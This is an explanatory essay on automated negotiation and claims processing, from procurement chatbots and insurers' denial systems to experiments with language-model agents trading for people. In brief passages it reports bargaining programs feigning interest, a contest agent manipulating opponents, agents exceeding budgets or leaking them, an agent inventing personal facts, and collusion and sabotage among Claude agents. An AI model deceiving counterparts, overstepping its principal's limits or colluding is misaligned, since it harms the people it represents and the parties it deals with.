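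*Brave new procurement deals* reports an experiment in which suppliers negotiated with chatbots given different instructions. When the researchers had told the chatbot to compete, the suppliers' language resembled the chatbot's more closely, and the suppliers became more insistent and intimidating. A company that sets its chatbot to bargain hard may therefore face harder bargaining from suppliers.

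The Canadian pilot still involved human buyers. By 2025, Walmart was using AI to agree on restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). Maersk, the shipping company, had a person approve each final agreement.

### Software on both sides

Suppliers have since begun to automate their side of negotiations. In *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, Holland (2026) counts the purchases on Keelvar, a purchasing platform he founded and runs, in which a buyer's agent ran the bidding and at least one supplier's agent bid. There were 74 in December 2025 and 1,420 in July 2026, or about 8% of all purchases on the platform that month. July was unusually busy, and the three-month average was 668.

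The procedure resembles Smith's 1980 contract net, except that here the programs work for companies that want different prices. The buyer's agent can also send feedback and invite a better bid. A supplier enters its pricing rules once, such as a base rate for freight plus surcharges, and its agent applies them to each request. Holland finds that these agents are spreading fastest where requests are frequent and urgent and the price follows a formula. An agent can quote at night and on public holidays, when a rival's sales staff are not working.

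Some of these exchanges are closer to fast quoting than to bargaining. Holland counts a purchase as machine-to-machine even if only one of several suppliers used an agent, and he reports volumes and times but not prices. His figures are good evidence that, on one platform, software on both sides has moved beyond trials, but they don't show which side got the better deals. He predicts that more than half of Keelvar's purchases will be machine-to-machine by the end of 2027, though Keelvar sells the software and would benefit from that growth.

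### Cigna refuses 300,000 claims in two months

In late 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for pain in his bones. The test showed that he lacked vitamin D, but his insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter had refused roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

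Cigna kept a list, called PXDX, of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. A program compared claims with the list and flagged the mismatches. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

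Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that a refusal didn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Van Terheyden had received his test, but he was billed for it.

The PXDX list made small claims worth refusing. Before PXDX, a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars in nurses' and doctors' time, so Cigna paid many of these claims. In 2014, its managers considered adding a nerve test to the list. They estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. The managers acknowledged in their presentation that patients would have "a negative customer experience", but Cigna still added the test.

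Very few patients challenge such decisions, and Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal a PXDX refusal. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 claims of $350, five patients appeal and four of them win. If each appeal costs $200 to handle, the insurer pays $1,400 to the winners and $1,000 for handling. It spends $2,400 whether or not the other 95 refusals were correct, compared with $35,000 for paying all 100 claims.

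Insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the federal health programme for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a congressional committee's figures reported by ProPublica. A low appeal rate doesn't show that an insurer's refusals were right, though the share of all refusals that were wrong may be below 80%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

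Van Terheyden's appeal took until June 2022. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid. The Hospitalist reported that other members sued in California, alleging that the company had broken a rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims.

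### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses a program called nH Predict, through its subsidiary naviHealth, for patients in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. In November 2023, the estate of one patient, Gene Lokken, and other plaintiffs sued, alleging that the company used the program in place of doctors to cut off coverage. Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, denies that the tool decides coverage and describes it as a guide to the help a patient may need, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

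The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that UnitedHealth promised human review and didn't provide it, whether or not a law guarantees such review.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and how much the company expected to save on these claims by buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth can withhold the program's data, rules and source code. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than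 doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but the company took on naviHealth's staff and methods along with the program, and the denial rate alone can't separate their effects.

No court has decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after the lawsuit began.

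In August 2026 the two sides were arguing about premiums. The plaintiffs argue in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid, because their insurance was worth less without the doctor's review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. If the plaintiffs win on this theory, someone will have to calculate how much of a monthly premium pays for a doctor's review.

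### Software that writes appeals

Patients and hospitals can now automate their side as well. Holden Karau, a software engineer in San Francisco, built Fight Health Insurance, a free website that drafts an appeal from a denial letter. Counterforce Health, a company in North Carolina, also helps patients write appeals, and Waystar sells hospitals a tool that drafts them in bulk.

A draft appeal can make a small claim worth pursuing. Suppose a patient values an hour at $30 and has a 40% chance of recovering $350. The appeal is worth $140 on average, which is less than the $150 value of the five hours needed to read policies and write it. With a good draft, the patient might need only half an hour, worth $15. This calculation understates the draft's value to someone too ill to write five pages.

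It is less certain whether these tools raise the success rate. People who seek out an appeal website may have better cases or more determination than those who don't, so its users might succeed more often even if the website didn't help them. A fair test would give the tool to a random half of a group of patients with similar refusals.

### Job applications after the cover letter

The evidence on hiring is better because researchers have compared hiring before and after applicants got writing tools. Employers used to read a carefully written cover letter for its description of the applicant, and they could also take the effort behind it as a sign that the applicant was able and wanted that particular job.

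*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies what happened when Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, gave some of its workers a tool that writes cover letters. The letters became better matched to the job posts, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, with a larger drop among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' past jobs. That is sensible, but it makes things harder for newcomers, who have no past jobs on the site and could once make up for that with a good letter.

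Galdin and Silbert had already studied the same site in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), where they estimated how this loss of information could affect hiring. When they removed all the information that letters give about ability from their model of the market, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures simulate an extreme case, so they are better read as a warning than as a measurement of what has happened.

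In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023), Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gave a random selection from nearly half a million jobseekers help with writing their résumés. Employers hired those with the help 8% more often and were no less satisfied with them afterwards, so writing help doesn't always make hiring worse. That tool mostly corrected errors and improved the wording, which made real skills easier to see. But a tool that writes the whole cover letter can hide whether the applicant read the job post.

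Long before this, employers used software to filter applications by keyword or score them. When each applicant can send a hundred tailored letters in an evening, reading them all by hand becomes impractical, so employers have more reason to filter. Applicants who expect a filter then have more reason to use software to write applications that will pass it.

But screening software can do better than the procedure it replaces. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested an AI interviewer on about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human or AI interviewer, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants who spoke to the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job a month after starting. The AI interviews gave recruiters information they could use, while a keyword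 filter mostly discards information.

### Why each side automates whatever the other does

A hospital and an insurer illustrate the pressure on both sides to automate. The table uses invented figures to show each one's monthly gain or loss, in thousands of dollars, compared with a month in which both work by hand. Software costs each side that uses it 10, and if only one side has it, that side takes 30 from the other.

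| | Insurer reviews by hand | Insurer reviews with software |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital appeals by hand | Few refusals, few appeals. Hospital 0, insurer 0 | More refusals than the hospital can contest. Hospital −30, insurer +20 |
| Hospital appeals with software | More appeals than the insurer can answer. Hospital +20, insurer −30 | Many refusals, many appeals. Hospital −10, insurer −10 |

The hospital does better with software whether or not the insurer has it. If the insurer works by hand, software gains the hospital 20 instead of 0, and if the insurer has software, the hospital loses 10 instead of 30. The same is true for the insurer, so both buy it. Each ends up 10 worse off than at the start, and they exchange far more letters, but the decisions are no more accurate. Much the same happened to the trading firms that all paid for faster cables.

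The table leaves out the staff time that software can save. If the software saves each side 25, both end up 15 better off in the bottom right cell, even if the decisions are no better. The table also leaves out the patient, who gains whenever an appeal overturns a wrong refusal.

Appeals that are easy to file could discourage bad refusals. In the example of the $350 claims, each appeal costs the insurer $200 to handle and has an 80% chance of costing it another $350, for an average of $480. Refusing every claim then costs more than paying every claim once about 73% of patients appeal. That rate is far above 5%, but a hospital whose software contests every refusal could reach it.

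The insurer can remove its own incentive to get the first decision right by automating its appeals department. If handling an appeal costs almost nothing, the average cost of refusing a claim drops to $280, which is less than the cost of paying it, even when everyone appeals. A rule charging the insurer $100 for every refusal overturned on appeal could restore the incentive by raising the average to $360, slightly more than the cost of paying the claim in the first place.

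Purchasing fits the table less well, because much of the new activity there isn't a dispute over the same money. Holland says most of the growth on Keelvar came from purchases that previously had no competitive bidding, where an employee might have asked one supplier for a quote. If that is right, small suppliers can now compete for work they would never have heard about before. Human-run purchases on the platform also grew, to about 1,700 a month, so the agents don't seem to have replaced people in the large negotiations.

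Some contracts are still too small to justify the cost of automated negotiation. In 2021, one of Pactum's price plans charged $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation, on top of an annual licence of $120,000. At a saving of 1.5%, a contract has to be worth $40,000 a year for the first year's savings to cover the smallest fee.

### What institutions gain

The best evidence of lower costs is Cigna's estimate of $2.4 million, because its managers prepared it to make a decision, not to advertise a product. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that the approach had undoubtedly saved billions, but that is his own estimate. Pactum's chief executive told Kahn that customers gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal, well above the result of Walmart's pilot. Some of these savings shifted the cost to someone else, as when Cigna saved $350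 on a blood test and van Terheyden owed it instead. An institution can also be wrong about its own savings, as the Australian government was with Robodebt.

Software completes purchases faster than people do, but averages can exaggerate the difference. On Keelvar, the average purchase took about 26 days in early 2023 and under two days in mid-2026. Over the same period, the platform added thousands of small purchases, which are naturally quick, so the average would have fallen even if individual purchases had not become faster. A better figure is Holland's estimate that customers typically cut the time by 78% when they move the same kind of purchase from people to agents.

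Scale is the easiest gain to confirm because anyone with the records can count cases, though the counts don't measure whether the decisions were good. A team of buyers could not hold 2,000 negotiations at once, and Cigna's doctors could not have read 300,000 files in two months.

The evidence for consistency is thinner. Holland reports that suppliers value receiving complete requests, because an agent doesn't start the bidding until it has all the details. A program also applies poor rules consistently. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims marked for refusal lacked even the patient's race and gender, so the list treated patients the same way even though they may have differed in medically important ways.

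Distance from blame is the hardest gain to prove, because no company would present it as a benefit and it may not be deliberate. At Cigna, the doctors who signed refusals and the people who wrote the list could each attribute the decision to the other. When the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case asked who had taken part in decisions to end coverage, UnitedHealth named only the doctors who had reviewed the original plaintiffs' claims and said a full list would include thousands of current and former employees. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled that naming only those doctors was not enough.

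## Experiments with language-model agents bargaining for people, 2017 to 2026

Walmart's small suppliers negotiated with its chatbot without a program of their own, and individuals dealing with a company are usually in the same position. Language models could change this, because people can tell a language-model agent what they want in ordinary sentences. Kasbah's users could tell their agents little more than an item, two prices, a deadline and one of three settings.

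Researchers trained programs to bargain in English before today's language models existed. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook collected 5,808 conversations in which people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person privately knew how many points each object was worth to them. Programs trained only to imitate these conversations gave in too easily. When the researchers trained them further to win points, they bargained harder, and some feigned interest in an object worth nothing to them so that they could give it up as a concession. The researchers gave each program its exact point values, so it never had to find out from a person what to bargain for.

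### A market run by agents in Anthropic's office

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, set up a one-week market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write a mandate for each agent. Each employee had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

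The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software picked an agent at random for each turn, and that agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Unlike Kasbah's agents, which used a fixed set of messages, these agents bargained in their own words. The employees could not approve a deal, answer a question or change an instruction once trading had started. This restriction was deliberate, and Anthropic said it doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment. Keeping the employees out made the results easier to interpret than Kasbah's, where guests kept interfering.

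The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, or roughly $22 per deal. Each deal has two sides, so the average employee took part in about 5.4 deals. Afterwards, the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

One employee, Rowan, wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In one version of the market, this agent advertised for a bike and said in the same message that it could spend up to $100. Another agent offered an old folding bike that needed repairs for $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on the seller's counteroffer of $65. The price was well below Rowan's limit, but few human buyers would open by announcing the most they could pay. Kasbah's agents could not make this mistake because their messages were too simple.

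### What people gained from a stronger agent

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees knew there were several markets but not how they differed or which one would count. The one that counted used only Opus, so nobody lost real money by having the weaker agent.

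Participants received their models at random, so the comparison is a good test of the agent quality gap. The table shows Anthropic's main estimates. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
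| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences matter because the average item cost only about $20. Someone who made three sales and three purchases with Haiku instead of Opus would lose about $8 on the sales and $7 on the purchases, or roughly 13% of the money that changed hands. Some differences were much larger. A Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35, while an Opus agent asked $60 for the same stone and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. The same buyer paid $65 for the folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

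Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both agents used Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, but the two averages cover different sets of items, which may explain some of the difference. The table's estimate is the better guide because it compares the same items across markets. Even the table's estimates depend on which deals the agents chose to make, and Anthropic points out that the figures might overstate Opus's effect on price if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

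If both sides have the stronger agent, most of the price advantage disappears. Added together, the two effects would raise the average price by only 23 cents if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus. Tougher settings in the concession formula of Faratin and colleagues also cancelled out. People might therefore pay for better agents mainly to avoid falling behind. Anthropic would benefit if they did, because it sells both models and charges more for Opus.

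A better agent could still be worth having if it found trades that would otherwise not happen. The extra two deals per person are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because Opus agents may have taken deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The real market, with only Opus agents, produced 186 deals. The other three markets averaged about 199. One of those was also all Opus and two included many Haiku agents, so the comparison is not clean, but it gives no sign that weaker agents reduced the total number of deals.

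Other experiments have found larger or smaller gaps, depending on the models and the goods. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn that agent markets could worsen inequality across whole economies.

### Whether people can tell that their agent did badly

After the trading, Anthropic asked the employees to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4, although the Haiku users got worse prices.

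People probably couldn't tell when a weaker agent had got them a worse deal. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no particular reason to think it could have sold for $65. Few people know the market price of a used folding bike to within $10, and a weaker agent made a difference of only about a quarter of that on average. The average rating near 4 could still include some deals that people thought were unfair, since ratings of 2 and 6 also average 4.

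Anthropic also showed the employees everything their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the four results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. If each person had chosen between the two by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

The evidence supports only a more cautious version of Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test. Even if two thirds of all users preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would, more often than not, include fewer than 20 who did. The employees were also ranking collections of different goods, so a person who got a wanted book from Haiku and a slightly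 better price on an unwanted lamp from Opus could sensibly prefer the Haiku result.

It seems clear that any effect on satisfaction was too small to be a reliable warning. Outside an experiment, people would have even less information, because they would see only their own agent's deal. A marketplace could help by showing each user recent sale prices for similar items. Without something like this, a person might use a weak agent for years and blame the market for the prices.

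The employees were generally happy with the experience, and 46% said they would pay for a service like it. A company offering one could therefore keep customers satisfied without getting them particularly good prices.

### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some employees asked for a friendly agent, partly because they would be dealing with colleagues. Others wanted theirs to start with very low offers and negotiate hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify those who had given aggressive instructions, then compared their results with everyone else's.

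Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more, which could easily be chance. The asking prices sellers gave therefore seem to have mattered more than the request to be tough, though people with higher asking prices may have owned better things.

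A competition run by MIT researchers gave a different impression of how much instructions matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, which then bargained against everyone else's. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions and chance. The March 2025 draft describes 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. By the time the paper was published, there had been more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

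The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job. In the last two, they could gain by trading one term for another, as in the example of the repair firm and the retailer. The researchers recorded how much each agent won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how quickly they finished and what impression the agent left on the other side. They used another language model to score every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance, and one researcher checked some of the scores.

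Warm agents reached more deals, although many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win. When there was a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more. If a dominant agent earned 60 points per deal and closed 60% of its negotiations, it would average 36 points per negotiation. A warm agent that earned 50 points per deal but closed 80% would average 40. In the draft, warm agents came out ahead in total points when they bargained over several terms. The toughest programs of Faratin and colleagues had fallen behind for a similar reason.

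Politeness may matter between two programs because language models learn from text written by people, who are more likely to walk away from someone unpleasant. But warmth might explain less of the result than it appears to. Nobody assigned warm instructions at random, so the entrants who wrote them may have been better at writing instructions in general. The statistical model compared only warmth and dominance, so it could not correct for this. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. For example, a supplier that depends on Walmart's business would probably keep negotiating with a rude chatbot.

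Before making an offer, the overall winner's agent ranked its goals, worked out the value of each term, set a price at which it would walk away, considered what the other side might want and compared several strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and was better than 93% of agents at winning value for itself and better than 97% at leaving a good impression. The agent that claimed the most value did so partly by manipulating its opponents. Its designer reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation tools to large corporations.

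These results are compatible with Anthropic's. The MIT entrants could test their instructions against other agents and had five days to improve them for the final round. Anthropic's employees mostly described a bargaining style during a short chat. An instruction to bargain hard adds little if an agent is already trying to get a good price, while a procedure for preparing changes what the agent does before it makes an offer. The MIT competition can't show whether the model matters more than the instructions, since every agent used the same model.

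Anthropic later compared the effects of the model and its instructions directly by running the same book-swap markets dozens of times and varying both. *Project Swap* (2026) reports that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did, but the experiment tested only one set of the many instructions people could write. Anthropic's report on the earlier market cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) as finding that performance depended on both people's characteristics and how they instructed their agents. If so, people who write good instructions may have an advantage even when everyone has the same model.

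### Agents that spend too much

An agent that negotiates skilfully can still ignore its instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models as buyers and sellers of real products, including electronics, cars and homes. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller's agent had the wholesale price, which another language model had estimated. The buyer's agent was told to reject any price above its budget. The researchers set five budgets for each of 50 products, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. Every model bargained with every other model and with itself, which comes to about 20,000 negotiations.

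Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main test, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 did so in about 6%. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and bought the phone.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, but it exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. So agent quality doesn't follow a single scale, and ranking agents by price alone could lead someone to choose one that is more likely to overspend.

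The nine models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these error rates may overstate those of current models. The errors are possible because a language model treats a budget as an instruction, which it may not follow. In Kasbah, the limit was part of the pricing formula, so an agent could not offer more. A developer can get the same protection by enforcing the limit outside the model, for example with a payment system that blocks any charge above $500, whatever the agent agreed to.

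A payment limit would not have prevented some of the other failures that Zhu and colleagues found. Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget. The buyer's agent revealed it despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent then raised its price towards that amount. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models in the test did not overpay in this way.

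Agents with large budgets also bargained less. They tended to accept the first price they could afford, although the researchers had told them to get the lowest price. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the budget where agents bargained least than at the one where they bargained most. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a deal at a discount. But if agents do stop bargaining once a price is affordable, their principals have a reason to mislead them. Someone willing to pay $1,000 for a laptop might get a better price by claiming a limit of $800. But the agent would then reject an offer of $850 that its principal would have accepted.

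Some buyers' agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller's agent had given its final one, until the experiment's 30-round limit ended the talks. This happened most often with weaker models on low budgets. The buyer loses little except time and computing fees, unless someone else buys the item in the meantime.

To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that several pairs of models had all completed. Their benchmark had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, on both sides. Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 1% to 2% more than the benchmark, and sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less. On a $30,000 car, a buyer would lose up to $600 and a seller up to $4,200. For a dealer who had bought the car for $24,000, a $4,200 loss would cut the profit by 70%, from $6,000 to $1,800.

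In Anthropic's market, the stronger model had helped buyers and sellers about equally. One possible reason for the difference is that sellers in the simulation started with a retail price and mainly had to defend it, so a weak seller had more to lose. Consumers lost less than sellers, but a shop can afford a good agent and use it for every sale. Zhu and colleagues worry about people whose phones run small models while merchants use large ones on powerful servers. A loss of 2% on everything a household buys would add up, even though no single purchase would look suspicious.

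### What an agent knows about its principal

The simulated buyers' only goal was a low price, and the MIT agents were assigned their goals. Anthropic's employees had their own preferences, and a ten-minute interview could cover only some of these.

When the employees met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very accurately but had no record of the first snowboard. The deal still counted as a success because the totals measured deals and prices, not whether anyone needed the goods.

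Claude was good at following the wishes people did mention, however strange. Rowan's agent stayed in character as a cowboy even when it was selling a toy dog. Another employee, Mikaela, told her agent it could buy itself a gift for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and Anthropic now keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

The agents also made things up. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and in the long discussion that followed, an agent wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person chatting online. The two employees went ahead with the day out, and the invented move did no harm. In a negotiation with a landlord, someone whose agent made a false statement about where they live could lose the flat, or at least the landlord's trust.

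Anthropic's later book-swap experiment measured how much an agent had learned about the person it represented. Employees from six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the agent's.

For each pair of books, they checked whether the agent and the person preferred the same one. Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents agreed with the people they represented on 61%, or about 27 pairs. Random guessing would agree on about 22. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though the agents still preferred the wrong book in nearly four out of ten pairs. Many of these mistakes were probably between books the person liked about equally, but the percentage doesn't distinguish them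 from more serious errors, such as preferring a book the person would never want to read.

Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Better bargaining would not solve this. If an agent ranks histories above crime novels for a reader who prefers crime novels, greater skill makes it more likely to get her a history. Anyone who judged the agent by its own ranking would consider it an excellent negotiator.

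More information would help, but people have to spend time providing it. Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews for their simulated citizens. That would be far too long for a free book but might be reasonable for a house. An agent could also learn from a person's emails and past purchases, which takes less effort but means handing over a lot of private information.

Sometimes one well-timed question would be enough, like the one Kasbah's buying agents asked about uncertain matches. If the snowboard agent had asked "Do you still need one of these?", the employee could have answered in a few seconds. But the agent would have needed a reason to ask, and based on the interview alone, a snowboard looked like exactly what he wanted.

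### Choosing among many sellers

In most of these experiments, agents had few possible partners. Researchers at Microsoft built a larger simulated market, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues describe in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Agents for customers searched for businesses such as restaurants, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, compared their offers and paid for one. The researchers could then calculate how close each customer came to the best available deal.

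The best models did well when the search gave them an ideal list of businesses, but their results became much worse as the market grew. This is a serious weakness because people often expect an agent to be most useful when there are too many options to compare by hand.

Every model the researchers tested also tended to accept the first offer it received. The researchers estimated that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If real shopping agents behaved this way, restaurants would gain more from faster software than from better food, much as trading firms gained from faster cables. A simple remedy would be to wait until a deadline and then compare all the offers, as a manager could in Smith's contract net. The bias might well disappear in later models, but a marketplace that collects offers until a deadline would not have to rely on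 that.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. According to the study, agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They have more trouble with long-lasting relationships between equals that have different goals and no one in charge. Agents that represent different people in a market have this kind of relationship.

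Anthropic also warns that a habit that is harmless in one agent may cause trouble when many agents share it. The results from the simulated market make this plausible. A customer whose agent takes the first offer may get a slightly worse dinner, but if every agent does this, it changes what restaurants compete on. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this problem, just as testing a single fund would not have revealed the danger of portfolio insurance.

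### Volunteers and small stakes

The people in Anthropic's market were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. They probably trusted Claude more than most people would, and they had reason to be kind to each other. The company did not try to make the market especially competitive. A stranger selling a used car would have more to gain from hiding a fault, so the buyer's agent would need to be more suspicious than these agents did.

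This limits some findings more than others. Haiku was assigned at random, so employees' enthusiasm for AI can't explain why Haiku users got worse prices than Opus users, though the size of the gap could be very different elsewhere. The high satisfaction and the willingness to pay are much less likely to apply to the general public. Of the 69 employees who took part, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it.

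Low stakes could affect the results in either direction. People selling a house would spend longer on their agent's mandate than people clearing out a cupboard, and would check the result more carefully. But a mistake would cost far more. A buyer who overpaid by 2% on a $400,000 house would lose $8,000, and would have no second sale of the same house to compare the price with. By the test of Guttman and colleagues, a book swap is among the safest tasks to delegate, yet even there the agents had trouble with people's preferences.

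The larger experiments have the opposite weakness. The MIT competition and the simulated markets produced thousands of negotiations, but no one was going to receive the chair or the restaurant meal. These experiments can measure whether an agent gets a good price or stays within a budget, but not whether the person it represents would have been pleased. Among them, only Anthropic's two markets had agents acting for people who would receive the goods, and all of those people were Anthropic employees.

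The man with two snowboards had agreed in advance to honour his agent's deals. But someone whose agent spends $900 on a phone instead of $500 may want to cancel the sale, and whether the seller has to accept that is a legal question.

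## Who is bound when machines make a deal, 1999 to 2026

A shopper whose agent orders a phone for $900 despite a $500 limit will probably have to pay. The shop received an order and a valid payment, and it could not see the limit. Most legal systems treat an order from someone's software as that person's own order. The shopper may be able to return the phone, since consumers in the EU generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, whether or not an agent made a mistake.

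### Contracts that nobody reads

A contract requires two parties to agree, which is a problem when their computers trade without either of them knowing. In 1999, American lawyers drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has since adopted. Section 14 allows programs to form a contract between their owners even if no person knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. The official commentary compares such a program to a tool, whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters thought programs might one day learn and act on their own, and left it to the courts to adapt if that happened.

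Section 14 deals with only one objection to these contracts, so a court can still refuse to enforce a deal because of fraud or certain kinds of mistake. The act also lets people undo some of their own errors. If someone types 100 instead of 10 and the shop's program offers no chance to correct it, that person can cancel by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods. The outcome is less clear when the customer's own agent orders 100 instead of 10, because the customer hasn't typed anything wrong.

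A 2005 United Nations convention applies much the same rule to contracts between businesses in different countries, but not to purchases for personal or household use. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* lists the convention as one of five texts on electronic commerce that the UN's trade law commission has produced since 2000.

The newest of the five is the Model Law on Automated Contracting. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers contracts that involve AI and deals between machines. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 4 December 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024), but it has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

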